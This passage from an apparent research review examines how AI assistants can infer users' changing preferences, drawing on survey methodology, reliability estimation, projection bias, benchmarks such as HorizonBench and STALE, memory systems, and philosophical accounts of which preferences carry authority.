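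Other researchers blamed the questions. In *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response* (1975), Achen argued that nearly all the inconsistency in the earlier data came from vague questions and answer categories. On this account, people know roughly what they want but don't always translate it into somebody else's wording in the same way. Smith thinks both sides distinguished too sharply between having an attitude and having none. People range from those who have never heard of an issue, through those with weak or confused feelings about it, to those with firm views, and it is unclear where having no attitude ends.

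Zaller and Feldman think that most people have reasons, or "considerations", on both sides of an issue and answer questions from whichever ones come to mind. They reject the assumption that a person normally has one attitude per issue. Vincent Sartori, a man in a study they cite, had plenty of opinions about whether the government should guarantee incomes, but they conflicted and he couldn't decide. He thought that most rich people didn't deserve their money, but he was also angry at people on welfare who refused to work.

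Their view also explains why the order of questions matters so much. In an experiment during the Cold War, 37% of Americans were willing to let communist reporters into the United States. When interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia, which most people favoured, 73% were. The question about American reporters presumably made people think about fairness. Vague questions could explain random variation in one person's answers, but they don't easily explain why a whole group's answers move in one direction.

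Psychologists who study decisions, including Paul Slovic, argue that people often construct a preference as they answer questions about it. In a well-known kind of experiment, people choose between a bet with a good chance of a small win and one with a small chance of a large win. Many choose the safer bet but ask a higher price to sell the riskier one, so their ranking of the two bets depends on how the experimenter asks. Making a choice can also change what a person wants afterwards. According to *Constructive Alignment* (2026), this happens most often when the original preference was weak or uncertain.

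If Converse is right about some question, such as which airline alliance Maria prefers, an assistant has no latent preference to infer. Its model would need a third state in which she has no view and gives either answer equally often. If Achen is right, she does have a preference and the ordinary model is a good description. Clearer questions would then make her answers more consistent.

If Zaller and Feldman are right, only her mix of considerations lasts. Suppose she says "ask" in seven weeks out of ten. The model would treat the other three answers as mistakes and infer that she wanted to be asked throughout, but she may have meant all ten statements. If Slovic is right, the assistant's question may create the preference. Her later answers would then match her first because it settled the matter, so the match would not show that she had wanted this before anyone asked.

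### Why repeated answers don't settle the dispute

The first three views can predict nearly the same series of answers. Suppose a question has two equally popular answers and nobody's opinion changes. In a version of Converse's model, 36% of people have a fixed attitude and 64% guess. In a version of Achen's, everyone has an attitude and reports it correctly 80% of the time. In a version of Zaller and Feldman's, each person has mixed feelings, and 80% of the considerations that come to mind for that person favour one side.

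| View | Same answer twice | Same answer three times | Same answer four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converse | 68% | 52% | 44% |
| Achen | 68% | 52% | 41% |
| Zaller and Feldman | 68% | 52% | 41% |

The first two rows match for every possible series of three answers, so under these assumptions three interviews could not distinguish Converse's model from Achen's, however many people took part. The models begin to differ with a fourth interview. *The Importance of Knowing "What Goes with What"* (Freeder, Lenz and Turney, 2019) cites research on four-interview panels that supports Converse and Zaller over the idea that the questions are at fault.

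No number of interviews would distinguish the last two rows, because a person who reports a fixed attitude correctly 80% of the time gives the same pattern of answers as one whose considerations are split 80 to 20. To choose between them, a researcher has to change what is on people's minds, as in the experiment with the reporters. Even that evidence is open to dispute, because an earlier question can also give people new information. *Decomposing Public Opinion* (Lauderdale, Hanretty and Vivyan, 2018) mentions the argument that many such effects arise this way, in which case a changed answer may be a sensible response to a new fact.

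Freeder and colleagues tested whether the instability comes from the questions or from the people answering them. If the questions are at fault, averaging several on one subject should make everyone seem more consistent, because random errors partly cancel. They used four economic questions that 475 Americans answered in 1972 and again in 1976. Averaging all four raised the correlation between the two years from 0.43 to 0.61. But that correlation was 0.88 among people who knew where the presidential candidates stood on all four issues, and only 0.36 among those who didn't know on any. From this and similar surveys, they conclude that only about 20% to 40% of Americans have stable views on many issues.

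Both groups answered the same questions, so the wording alone can't explain the gap between 0.88 and 0.36. Part of the gap could come from how much people in each group differ from one another. If the views of those who follow politics are more spread out, the same errors will reduce their correlation less. Stable answers also don't prove that people have thought about an issue. Those who knew the parties' positions were stable mainly when they agreed with their own party, and Freeder and colleagues acknowledge that some may just give the party's position when an interviewer asks. Maria might likewise say "ask" every week because that is her company's policy.

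Many of Maria's preferences are closer to her daily life than economic policy is, so she is more likely to have settled views on them. Smith lists closeness to everyday life among the things that researchers associate with consistent answers. Zaller later accepted that his earlier theory had overlooked attitudes that are harder to shape. The same person probably has more definite latent preferences on some subjects than on others.

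### Separating noise from change with three surveys

When people's answers differ between two surveys, the correlation alone can't show how much of the difference is noise. In 1969, the sociologist David Heise showed how a third survey can separate the two. Suppose a large group of people rate, three times at equal intervals, how much they want an assistant to check with them. A person's rating xₜ is the sum of a latent preference τₜ and a random error eₜ:

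xₜ = τₜ + eₜ

Reliability, ρ, is the share of the variation in the ratings that comes from the latent preferences. Stability, s, is the correlation between people's latent preferences at one survey and at the next. If r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second ratings, and so on, then

r₁₂ = ρ · s₁₂

r₂₃ = ρ · s₂₃

r₁₃ = ρ · s₁₂ · s₂₃

Noise reduces each correlation by the same factor ρ, however far apart the surveys are. Real change reduces it once for every interval, so it has more effect on the correlation between the first survey and the third. Solving the equations gives

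ρ = r₁₂ · r₂₃ / r₁₃

s₁₂ = r₁₃ / r₂₃

Suppose neighbouring surveys correlate at 0.56, and the first and third correlate at 0.448. Reliability is then 0.56 × 0.56 / 0.448, or 0.70, and stability is 0.448 / 0.56, or 0.80 per interval. The correlation between the first and third surveys would also have been 0.56 if nobody had changed their mind, and 0.56 × 0.56, or about 0.31, if there had been no noise.

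Converse did an informal version of this calculation when he compared two-year and four-year correlations. His correlations hardly fell with time, so stability was close to 1 and reliability was between 0.3 and 0.5. Converse and Achen can both accept these figures but disagree about why reliability is low. The method doesn't distinguish people who guess from people who know what they want but answer a vague question.

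It also assumes, among other things, that the errors in different surveys are unrelated, which is false if people remember and repeat their last answer. If this adds 0.06 to the correlation between neighbouring surveys and nothing to the correlation between the first and third, the reliability estimate rises from 0.70 to 0.86 and the stability estimate falls from 0.80 to 0.72, so people seem to change their minds more than they do.

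People may repeat themselves even more if they can see what they said before. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) went back to 530 people who had written down, about two years earlier, how they wanted AI systems to behave. About 92% said their old answer still held, but the researchers had shown it to them first. It is easy to agree with a sensible paragraph you wrote yourself, so their agreement doesn't show that they would write the same thing again. An assistant that asks "You told me to check with you first, is that still right?" may get a yes for the same reason.

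The method also assumes that reliability is the same in every survey. In 1970, Wiley and Wiley proposed a version that instead assumes the amount of random error is constant, so reliability can rise if people come to differ more. In *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, Valera applied both versions to a knowledge test that 74 adults took once before a family planning training course and twice after it. The choice of version can matter here because a course can change how much people differ in what they know, which would change the test's reliability even if the amount of random error stayed the same.

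The last assumption, the Markov assumption from Maria's model, is that a person's next preference depends only on the current one. It fails if people return to old preferences. Suppose Maria wants to be asked whenever work is busy, which happens for a few weeks several times a year. If the surveys are six months apart, the method will count these swings as noise, although she means what she says each time. *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* shows that even minor violations of this assumption can bias the estimates badly, and that the estimates vary widely between samples when stability is low.

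A rough calculation shows how much sampling error can affect the estimates. With 160 people, a correlation of 0.448 has a standard error of about 0.06. If that correlation alone were off by up to one standard error in either direction, the reliability estimate could be anywhere from 0.61 to 0.81, and the stability estimate from 0.69 to 0.91.

Finally, because correlations describe a group, the method cannot identify who changed. It would also detect no change if everyone's wish to be asked grew by one point, since the correlations would stay the same. It could still give the assistant better starting values for Maria's model, because reliability limits how informative her statements can be and stability limits how often people like her change their minds.

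### 160 people over 13 weeks

The human study released with HorizonBench is one of the few that follow many everyday preferences closely. Li and colleagues surveyed the participants seven times and collected 83,024 ratings. In every survey, participants rated the same 52 items, such as spicy food, crowded places and competitive environments. They also rated six preferences linked to each of 470 planned events. Large shifts in ratings accompanied 17.5% of those events.

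An event counted towards the 17.5% if two to five of its six ratings moved by at least three points. Because participants reported several events each, Li and colleagues resampled whole participants to measure the uncertainty, which gave a range of 13.2% to 21.9%. This range doesn't account for the possibility that some of the large moves are response noise, and they don't estimate how many events would have qualified if nobody's preferences had changed.

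Such an estimate depends mainly on the reliability of the ratings. Suppose that the ratings have a standard deviation of 1.7 points, that no preference really changes, and that the errors follow a normal distribution and are independent of one another. Noise alone would then have roughly these effects:

| Reliability | Ratings that move three points or more | Events that would qualify |
|---|---|---|
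| 0.5 | 14% | 20% |
| 0.6 | 10% | 11% |
| 0.7 | 6% | 4% |
| 0.8 | 2% | under 1% |

Noise could produce the whole 17.5% if the ratings were as unreliable as typical survey questions about politics, where Zaller and Feldman put the share of error at half or more. With a reliability of 0.7, noise would produce about a quarter of the 17.5%. People probably know better whether they like spicy food than whether the government should provide fewer services, so the lower rows seem more likely. But I assumed the standard deviation, and a larger one would raise all of these figures.

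The large moves cluster, which is evidence that independent noise doesn't fully explain them. In the events that qualified, an average of 2.6 of the six ratings moved by three points or more. If the ratings had moved independently, and often enough for 17.5% of events to qualify, the average would have been about 2.2. The clusters could come from events that really changed several related preferences, or from tired participants who clicked through all six ratings carelessly.

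Researchers could narrow this down with the existing data by applying the three-survey method to the 52 recurring items, which participants rated seven times each, and by repeating the calculation for the cancelled events. If 10% of the cancelled events also qualified, the events themselves would explain less than half of the 17.5%. This comparison wouldn't be perfect either, because cancelling a plan can also change what a person wants.

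Even if all the large moves were real, 17.5% would not be the general rate of preference change, because participants chose six preferences that they expected the event to affect. A move that follows an event also need not be caused by it. The figure is some reason for Maria's assistant to raise the transition probability for related preferences when she starts a new job or moves house, but it can't be used to determine how large the increase should be.

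### What people leave out

People rarely state what they take for granted. The traveller who asked for the cheapest flight didn't mention long layovers, and Maria has never told the assistant not to sell her flat. She may say least about the preferences she is surest of, because it doesn't occur to her that anyone would act against them. An assistant that judged how much she cares about something by how often she mentions it would underestimate how much these preferences matter to her.

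People also give opinions they may not hold. In the 1978 General Social Survey, a national survey of Americans, interviewers asked people to place themselves on a scale from liberal to conservative. When the question didn't offer "don't know" as an option, only 4.7% said they didn't know, but when it did, 22.4% said so. Smith, who reports the experiment, also describes a 1956 study of adults in an Illinois community. Among those who didn't know a basic fact about an issue, between 62% and 83% still gave an opinion on it. Some of them may have had good reasons that didn't depend on the fact, but others were presumably guessing.

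The assistant can apply this to its own questions. If it asks "Should I book the morning flight or the evening one?", Maria may pick one even if she doesn't care. Adding "or doesn't it matter?" would let her say so. The assistant should then record "it doesn't matter" as a separate kind of statement. If it treated the answer as a neutral remark, it would keep looking for a preference she has just said she doesn't have.

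Silence can also be evidence, as with Maria's ten weeks without a complaint. Its strength depends on how much more often she is silent in one state than in the other. Suppose the assistant asks her before each booking, and she says nothing about it in 90% of weeks if she is cautious but in only 60% if she is delegating, because the questions then annoy her. A silent week favours caution by 1.5 to 1. Ten silent weeks would favour it by about 58 to 1 if her preference stayed the same and the weeks were independent.

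If the assistant had been booking without asking, Maria's silence would be evidence that she prefers to delegate instead. If she never saw the bookings because a colleague handled her travel, the assistant could learn nothing from her silence. The assistant needs a record of what it was doing while she was silent and whether she could have noticed. It also shouldn't count every quiet week as a new observation. A person who has given up complaining will stay silent for months, and the later months add little evidence to the first few weeks.

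The HorizonBench data include only people who completed all seven surveys, and Kirk and colleagues' 530 participants came from an original group of 1,500. People whose lives are changing quickly may be harder to survey again, in which case both studies make preferences look more stable than they are.

### Predicting one's own tastes

Many of Maria's instructions are about the future. When she says "always ask me about money", she is describing what she wants now and predicting that she will keep wanting it. She may describe her current preference correctly but be wrong that it will last.

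Economists call one common error projection bias. As Li and colleagues summarise the work of Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, who described it in 2003, people expect their future tastes to resemble their current ones more than they really will. A hungry shopper who buys too much food for the week is a familiar example. In a simple version, a person's prediction is a weighted average:

predicted taste = (1 − α) · actual future taste + α · current taste

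When α is 0 the prediction is correct, and when α is 1 the person expects no change. Suppose Maria's wish to be asked is 6 on a seven-point scale and will fall to 2 in three months, once she trusts the assistant. If α is 0.5, she will predict 4, correctly expecting to become more relaxed but underestimating the change by half.

In the HorizonBench study, Li and colleagues collected data that could test for projection bias. Participants forecast their own ratings for each remaining survey, up to twelve weeks ahead. From the third survey on, they could explain any forecast that had missed by two points or more. Li and colleagues don't report how accurate the forecasts were. They suggest comparing the forecasts with the later ratings, because projection bias would make the forecasts change less over time than the ratings.

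That comparison can mislead, because ratings also move at random in ways nobody can forecast. Even people who knew exactly how their tastes would change would forecast less change than their later ratings show. A better test would take everyone who forecast a one-point rise and average their actual rises, since random errors in the later ratings tend to cancel. An average rise of two points would suggest projection bias, while an average of one would not. Errors in the first rating would still distort the result somewhat, because people who accidentally rated an item too low will tend to rate it higher next time, whatever they forecast.

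Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) made a related claim about longer periods, which they called the end-of-history illusion. They surveyed more than 19,000 people and found that, at every age, people said they had changed more in the past ten years than they expected to change in the next ten. If a typical 30-year-old expects to change less over the next decade than a typical 40-year-old remembers changing over the last one, one of them is probably wrong.

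One objection is that the 40-year-old may be the one who is mistaken, since people don't remember their old tastes perfectly and may exaggerate how much they have changed. Another is that expecting little change can be reasonable even for someone who knows that change is likely. Suppose Maria's taste for travel will rise or fall by two points over ten years, with equal probability. Her best single prediction is that it will stay the same, although she is certain to be two points off. Asking people how much they expect to change, without asking in which direction, would avoid this problem but not the problem with memory.

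Whether or not the illusion is real, a prediction about next year deserves less weight than a statement about this week. When Maria says "always ask me about money", the assistant can treat it as strong evidence of what she wants now and weaker evidence of what she will want in a year. It shouldn't drop the instruction after a year, because her silence may only mean she takes it for granted. It can ask her again, preferably about a particular payment and without first reminding her of her old answer.

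## How well do language models track a changing preference?

An assistant built on a language model usually works from text, without a hidden Markov model or an explicit probability that Maria wants to delegate. In the simplest design, the model reads the whole past conversation before each reply. If the record is too long, a search program can pick out passages that resemble the current question, a method called retrieval. The model can also write notes about Maria and read those instead. In all these designs, the model works out what she wants now while it composes the reply, and nobody can look up how sure it is.

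Researchers test whether a language model tracks a changing preference by giving it a long conversation history and asking a question whose answer depends on the user's current preference. Most of these tests use invented users, because real conversations don't come with a record of what the user wanted.

### HorizonBench

To build HorizonBench, Li and colleagues used a program to decide what an invented user wants at each point over six months, then had language models write conversations to match. The researchers therefore know the latent preference throughout. The November 2026 version has 360 users, whose histories average about 4,300 turns, or roughly the length of a 400-page book.

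The program links related preferences, so one life event can change two to five of them at once. The user mentions the event in a short conversation without stating the new preferences. Later conversations only sometimes show them.

One invented user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she responds well to being comforted with stories. Over the autumn, events such as a fire at the restaurant and a national award change her preference to step-by-step plans. In December, nervous before a radio debate, she asks for "a confidence jolt". The model must choose among five replies that all suit the occasion. The correct one gives her three steps to follow, while another describes a scene, as she used to like.

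A question entered the benchmark only if five language models all answered it wrongly without seeing the history. This filter kept 4,245 of 45,006 candidates, of which 59% concern a preference that has changed.

The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of questions correctly. The average was 26.3%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Models can score below chance because the filter removes questions where the most natural-looking reply is correct, so a model that ignores the user and picks that reply will usually be wrong.

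All 25 models scored lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, with averages of 25.1% and 27.9%. When they answered wrongly and the old preference was among the options, they chose it 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their errors were spread evenly over the four wrong options.

These effects are small. The models got nearly three quarters of the questions about unchanged preferences wrong, so most of their difficulty has nothing to do with change. The pull of the old preference also depends on which language model wrote the conversations:

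| Model that wrote the conversations | Questions | Wrong answers that chose the old preference |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 981 | 38.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,052 | 25.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2,212 | 24.6% |

On the largest set, which makes up more than half of the benchmark, the models chose replies that fit the old preference slightly less often than an even spread would predict. The 25% baseline is also rough, because these replies may be more or less appealing than the other wrong ones for unrelated reasons. A better baseline would be how often models choose these replies without reading the history.

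The gap between changed and unchanged preferences grew to 5.7 points in a version with shorter histories, where the user had last expressed the preference within the past two weeks. The length of the histories therefore doesn't explain the gap.

The models don't seem to count mentions either. In two of the three sets, they were less accurate when the new preference came up more often than the old one (21.5% against 29.2%, and 20.8% against 34.4%). Counting mentions would have given the right answer in about two thirds of the histories, which is better than all 25 models did. But that count relies on the generator's record of what each conversation expressed, which the models had to infer.

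### Giving models only the relevant conversations

A model may fail because it can't find the evidence in a long history, or because it finds the evidence and doesn't draw the conclusion. To separate the two, Li and colleagues took 200 questions about changed preferences and cut each history down to the conversations that mattered. These were the ones expressing the old preference, the one mentioning the life event, and any later ones expressing the new preference. They gave these to two of the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon:

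| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The same, plus one sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations didn't help either model. Adding one sentence in which the user states her new preference raised their scores by 22 and 11 points. A paraphrase that never named the preference worked nearly as well, so the models weren't just matching words.

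With only the relevant conversations, GPT-6 Astra chose the old preference in 76 of its 146 wrong answers and Gemini 4 Argon in 47 of 84, over half for both. This is stronger evidence of a failure to update than the 29.2%. The models may have chosen the old preference partly because, for 109 of the 200 questions, it was the only one expressed in the conversations.

GPT-6 Astra got half of the questions wrong even after the user stated the change. Some of these errors may be due to replies that don't clearly express the intended preference, but probably not most of them. When the two models named the preference reflected in a single reply, they matched the generator's record about 82% of the time. GPT-6 Astra may give more weight to what would suit most people in the situation than to what this user has said she wants.

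The answers designated as correct are open to question, because a life event doesn't determine a person's new preference. For 60 questions, three annotators read the user's profile, the old preference and what the user had said about the event, then chose which of five preferences the user now had. The majority chose the designated answer for 86.7% of the questions. The annotators had an easier task than the models, since they knew which preference to think about and could guess that it had changed.

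All three annotators chose the designated answer for 42 of the 60 questions. Given the full history, Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.2% on these questions and GPT-6 Astra scored 33.3%. The sample is small, but ambiguous questions seem to account for a sizable share of Gemini 4 Argon's errors and few of GPT-6 Astra's.

In an HMM, a life event would raise the probability of a transition without making it certain. Suppose Maria is delegating with probability 0.04 when she mentions a promotion, and promotions lead 40% of cautious people to start delegating. The probability that she is delegating rises to 0.42 (0.04 × 0.9 + 0.96 × 0.4). The sensible response is to ask her, but HorizonBench doesn't allow this. In the benchmark's survey of real people, large shifts followed only 17.5% of events, so an assistant would often be right to keep following the old preference after hearing about an event.

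### Why retrieval and memory tools didn't help

Li and colleagues also replaced the full history with ten turns, which a search program chose by one of four methods. BM25 ranks turns by the words they share with the question, two other methods compare vectors that represent meaning, and the fourth takes the latest turns. All four methods lowered the accuracy of all five models tested. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy fell from 52.1% to between 40.3% and 42.8%, depending on the method.

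These methods look for text that resembles the question, but the evidence of a change often doesn't resemble it. For example, Mei Ling's request for confidence has little in common with her account of a fire. BM25 found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of questions, while drawing the same number of turns at random would have found it for 22.1%.

Neither of the newest models did better when given only the relevant conversations, which is in effect a perfect search. A search that returned more than ten of the several thousand turns would find more relevant material, but it may not help these models either.

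Memory tools summarise conversations as they arrive, before anyone knows what the later question will be. GPT-4.1 scored 19.9% with one such tool, Mem0, and 19.3% with the full history. In another test, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon wrote up to 400 words of notes on the relevant conversations, with instructions to record any changed preference and the reason for it. Both did worse with their notes than with the conversations themselves.

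Notes can lose evidence that becomes important later. If a model doesn't identify the fire as relevant, it may leave it out of the notes, and later remarks can't restore it. The forward algorithm also compresses the past, but it keeps the uncertainty as probabilities, so an ambiguous remark in week three still affects the estimate in week five. A note such as "likes stories" records a conclusion but not how certain it was.

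### What other tests vary

HorizonBench tests models indirectly, by having them choose a reply. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares direct and indirect questions about the same change. In one of its 400 scenarios, a user who cycles to work later mentions a broken leg. The model might have to say whether the user still cycles to work, respond to a request that assumes the user does, or suggest a commute for the week.

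The best plain model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall. It recognised changes when asked directly more often than it acted on them. When the old and new remarks concerned the same subject, such as two places of residence, it recognised the change 92% of the time when asked, took it into account in 71% of its suggestions, and rejected the outdated assumption in only 30% of requests that contained one. When the change had to carry over from one subject to another, as from the leg to the commute, the figures were 69%, 55% and 14%.

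The low scores on outdated assumptions are partly debatable. If a user asks for a bicycle maintenance plan because they ride every day, that request is also the latest evidence about them, and their injured leg may have healed. Some of the inferences are doubtful too. In one scenario, a desert scorpion in the user's boot is supposed to show that they have moved away from Portland, but they might have been on holiday.

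Chao and colleagues also examined where one memory tool, LightMem, failed. When new evidence arrived, its search retrieved the outdated memory in 60.5% of cases, but the tool classified it as needing an update in only 3.3% of those. Both the old and new memories then stayed in storage, and the model often answered from the old one.

A model can also infer changes that didn't happen. Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) try to measure both kinds of error in *BeliefShift*, using 2,400 series of conversations, 40% of them written by people. In some sessions the user revises an opinion after seeing new evidence, and in others nothing happens that should change it. After each session, the model estimates the user's opinions on a scale from −1 to 1.

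BeliefShift reports that models good at following real revisions are bad at staying stable when there is no new evidence. Any tracker faces such a trade-off, as Maria's assistant does when it sets her transition probabilities, but the paper's evidence for it is weak. With retrieval, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for following revisions and 0.61 for stability, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74 and 0.81. Across all seven models, however, the two scores tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.5.

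The stability score also has a flaw. Its published formula is

stability = 1 − average of cos(change in the model's estimate, change in the user's opinion)

where the cosine is 1 if the two changes point in the same direction. If the user's opinion doesn't change at all, the formula gives full marks whatever the model does. If the opinion shifts slightly, a model loses marks for following it. Unless Myakala and colleagues computed the score differently, GPT-4o's lower figure could partly reflect better tracking. Retrieval raised the revision score by 0.09 on average, but without it the models saw only the current session, so some improvement was to be expected. The models also date from 2024.

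*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) starts from 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots. To test updating, it gives a model its existing memories of a user and a new conversation, and the model keeps, adds or changes memories. GPT-5.2 did best, with an F1 score of 0.78. Two human annotators who did the task agreed with each other at only 0.84, so a model had little room to score higher, though Xiao and colleagues see the result as a ceiling that even strong models don't get past. GPT-5.2 also wrote the new conversations, which makes this part of the test less natural than the rest and may have given GPT-5.2 an advantage.

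AlpsBench also shows a drawback of memory tools. Although one tool raised GPT-4.1 mini's score from 0.41 to 0.72 for using what it knew about the user, all seven made the model worse at distinguishing facts about the user from role-play. If Maria once played a reckless tycoon in a game, an assistant with such a tool might mistake the tycoon's "just buy it" for her own wish.

Other tests keep the preference fixed and vary how the user expresses it. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RealPref, a test with 100 invented users and four ways of expressing a preference, from a plain statement to hints spread over several conversations. Models did much worse with hints than with plain statements, and worse in longer histories. On HorizonBench, by contrast, rewriting the users' remarks to be explicit or implicit changed average accuracy by only 1.5 points. Stating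 the old preference more plainly does not help a model notice that it has changed.

Guo and colleagues also found that multiple-choice questions can inflate a model's score. If a user dislikes something, the three wrong options may all contain it, and the model can pick the odd one out without knowing anything about the user. Scores were closer to chance when a model had to judge one option at a time. HorizonBench's filter guards against this, but the questions that remain are unusually hard.

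Remembering more about a user doesn't guarantee better replies, even when the user's preference stays the same. In Rahman, Sun and colleagues' *LikeBench* (2025), Qwen3 recalled 43 facts per invented user with 93% accuracy, and DeepSeek R1 recalled 17 with 86% accuracy. But the invented users liked DeepSeek R1's replies 28% more.

### Predicting sequences of symbols

Language models can do something close to tracking a hidden state when the observations are plain symbols. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Learn to Predict Hidden Markov Models In-context*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2025) generated sequences from 234 settings of an HMM. They gave open models from the Qwen and Llama families up to 2,048 symbols and asked for the next one. The models had no special training for this and had to learn the pattern from the sequence itself (in-context learning).

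Under good conditions, the language models' predictions came close to those of the Viterbi algorithm given the true probabilities. In a typical comparison with eight states and eight symbols, the language model also learned faster and more reliably than Baum–Welch, even though Baum–Welch was given the number of states.

The good conditions were low randomness and fast mixing, which means that the hidden state soon forgets where it started. A number λ₂ between 0 and 1 describes the speed of mixing, and lower values are faster. For a model with two states, it is

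λ₂ = (probability of staying in the first state) + (probability of staying in the second state) − 1

Maria's original model has λ₂ = 0.9 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.8. If she kept each preference for a year on average, the weekly λ₂ would be about 0.96. Dai and colleagues found that learning was much slower when λ₂ was 0.95 or higher than when it was 0.75 or lower. Maria's statements are also quite random, scoring 0.82 on a scale where 0 means that each state always produces the same statement and 1 means that all statements are equally likely.

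The language model had mixed results in predicting real behaviour. In one experiment, mice saw a stimulus on the left or right and turned a wheel to match it. After more than 1,000 trials, the language model predicted their choices with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 82.2% for a hidden Markov model designed by neuroscientists. In another, rats had to find out which side was currently more likely to give a reward, and the odds kept drifting. A longer record hardly improved the language model's predictions, and a specialised model did much better.

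Several differences could explain why this ability doesn't carry over to conversations. Conversations provide less data. Maria would need 19 years to make a thousand weekly statements, and the old preference appears only three or four times on average in the HorizonBench histories. The statements are also unlabeled, so the model has to find and interpret the few relevant ones.

The best evidence of a change may be an event that happens only once. A model can learn how often one symbol follows another from hundreds of examples, but Mei Ling's restaurant burns down only once. To infer how the fire affected her preferences, the model needs general knowledge about people, which it can't learn from the pattern of her earlier remarks.

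Predicting Maria's next "ask" also wouldn't show whether she is cautious or her manager is reading along. Dai and colleagues point out that transition and emission probabilities are hard to extract from a language model, so even perfect predictions wouldn't give the assistant a probability that she is delegating.

Researchers could test these explanations by reducing a HorizonBench history to a short list of labels and events for one preference, or by rewriting an HMM sequence as ordinary remarks. If models were much more accurate with the list than with the full history, their main problem would be finding and interpreting the statements. Otherwise, it would be inferring the change.

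### Adding an explicit state

Another approach is to store the user's current state outside the language model. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that sorts memories into fixed categories such as health and daily routine. When a new conversation arrives, a language model picks out anything that may have changed. The system then collects older memories in the same category and in other categories the change could affect. The language model decides whether to keep each memory, replace it, mark it as out of date or mark the current state as unknown. Later replies can rely only on memories that are still active.

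With GPT-4o mini as the language model, this raised the overall score on STALE from 8.7% to 68.0%. The table gives the share of correct responses, with changes within one subject before the slash and changes that carry over to another subject after it:

| | GPT-4o mini alone | GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | Gemini 3.1 Pro alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognises the change when asked | 30% / 10% | 91% / 89% | 92% / 69% |
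| Rejects an outdated assumption | 0% / 0% | 78% / 75% | 30% / 14% |
| Applies the change unprompted | 11% / 2% | 32% / 43% | 71% / 55% |

Most of CUPMem's gain comes from direct questions and outdated assumptions, where it helps to label a memory as no longer valid. CUPMem also made GPT-4o mini better at applying a change unprompted, the task closest to an assistant's everyday work, but GPT-4o mini remained well behind Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no such system. The same team designed the system and the test, so a trial on HorizonBench or on real conversations would be more convincing.

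*PACMI* (2026) proposes a similar system that records dependencies between memories, so that when one changes, the system reviews those that depend on it. It keeps outdated memories as history instead of deleting them. That would help with retractions, because an assistant that has deleted Maria's "just book it" can't reconsider what she meant by it.

CUPMem gives each memory a single label, so its output is more like a Viterbi path than filtered probabilities. It can represent doubt only with the label "unknown". Two signs that Maria has started to delegate might each be too weak to change the label, so the system could miss a change that the two signs together make probable.

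A fuller combination would have the language model estimate how likely each remark is in each state, and how much each event raises the chance of a change. The forward algorithm would then combine these estimates. After Maria's promotion, the assistant would calculate a probability of 0.42 and could use it to decide to ask her. Language models might estimate these probabilities poorly. Someone would also have to list the possible states in advance, which is much harder for everything a person might want than for one question about bookings. HorizonBench records the true state at every point, so researchers could use it to check whether preferences that such a system gives a probability of 0.8 are current about 80% of the time.

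## Which of a person's changing preferences express their values?

In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She then asks it for fast food. If the assistant already knew that she meant both the instruction and the request, more evidence about what she wanted at either time wouldn't settle whether to place the order.

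Philosophers disagree about which preferences have authority in a case like this. Their accounts also make different statements of Alice's relevant.

### What she wants now

One answer is that the assistant should order the food, because that is what Alice wants now. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) discusses a related view, the present-aim theory, on which people should act on their current aims and give no special weight to future ones. The best argument for this answer is based on autonomy. Alice is an adult, and the risk to her health is hers to take. If the assistant could hold her to any past instruction, each new instruction would slightly reduce her control over the assistant.

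However, she was also exercising her autonomy when she gave the earlier instruction. She asked the assistant to refuse because she expected to make this request. The economist Thomas Schelling studied people who can't keep the rules they set for themselves, and Carroll and colleagues note that such people often turn to someone else to enforce those rules. An assistant that always follows her present preference can't enforce the rules she set earlier.

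On this view, the assistant needs only the filtered probability that Alice holds each preference today. Her old instruction is evidence of what she wants now, but her new request largely overrides it.

### What she endorses

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), Harry Frankfurt pointed out that people have desires about their own desires, which he called second-order desires. His unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. When he takes the drug, he acts on a desire he doesn't identify with. If Alice craves fast food in this way, the assistant should refuse to order it. But if she has decided that life is too short for dieting, she endorses her desire, and the assistant should order the food.

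This fits Alice's case well, because her first instruction was about how to treat her later wants. The main objection, which Gary Watson raised in 1975, is that a second-order desire is just another desire. If it needs a third-order desire to give it authority, there is no obvious place to stop. Second-order desires can also change. According to Carroll and colleagues' summary, the economist David George argued that most changes are in first-order preferences, and that people can still judge such a change as long as their second-order preferences don't change too. Second-order preferences would then help a person judge a craving, but not a conversion that changes what they endorse as well as what they want.

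Statements such as "don't let me" and "I wish I didn't want this" are direct evidence of what someone endorses. "Forget the diet" is harder to interpret. Suppose that in a given week Alice has a 10% chance of having a craving and a 2% chance of giving up dieting for good, and that she would ask for fast food in either case. If she asks for fast food, a craving is five times as likely as her having given up the diet. But if she would say "forget the diet" 60% of the time when she has given it up and 10% of the time when she has a craving, hearing those words makes the two explanations nearly equally likely. The assistant would learn more by asking her again the next morning, when she isn't hungry.

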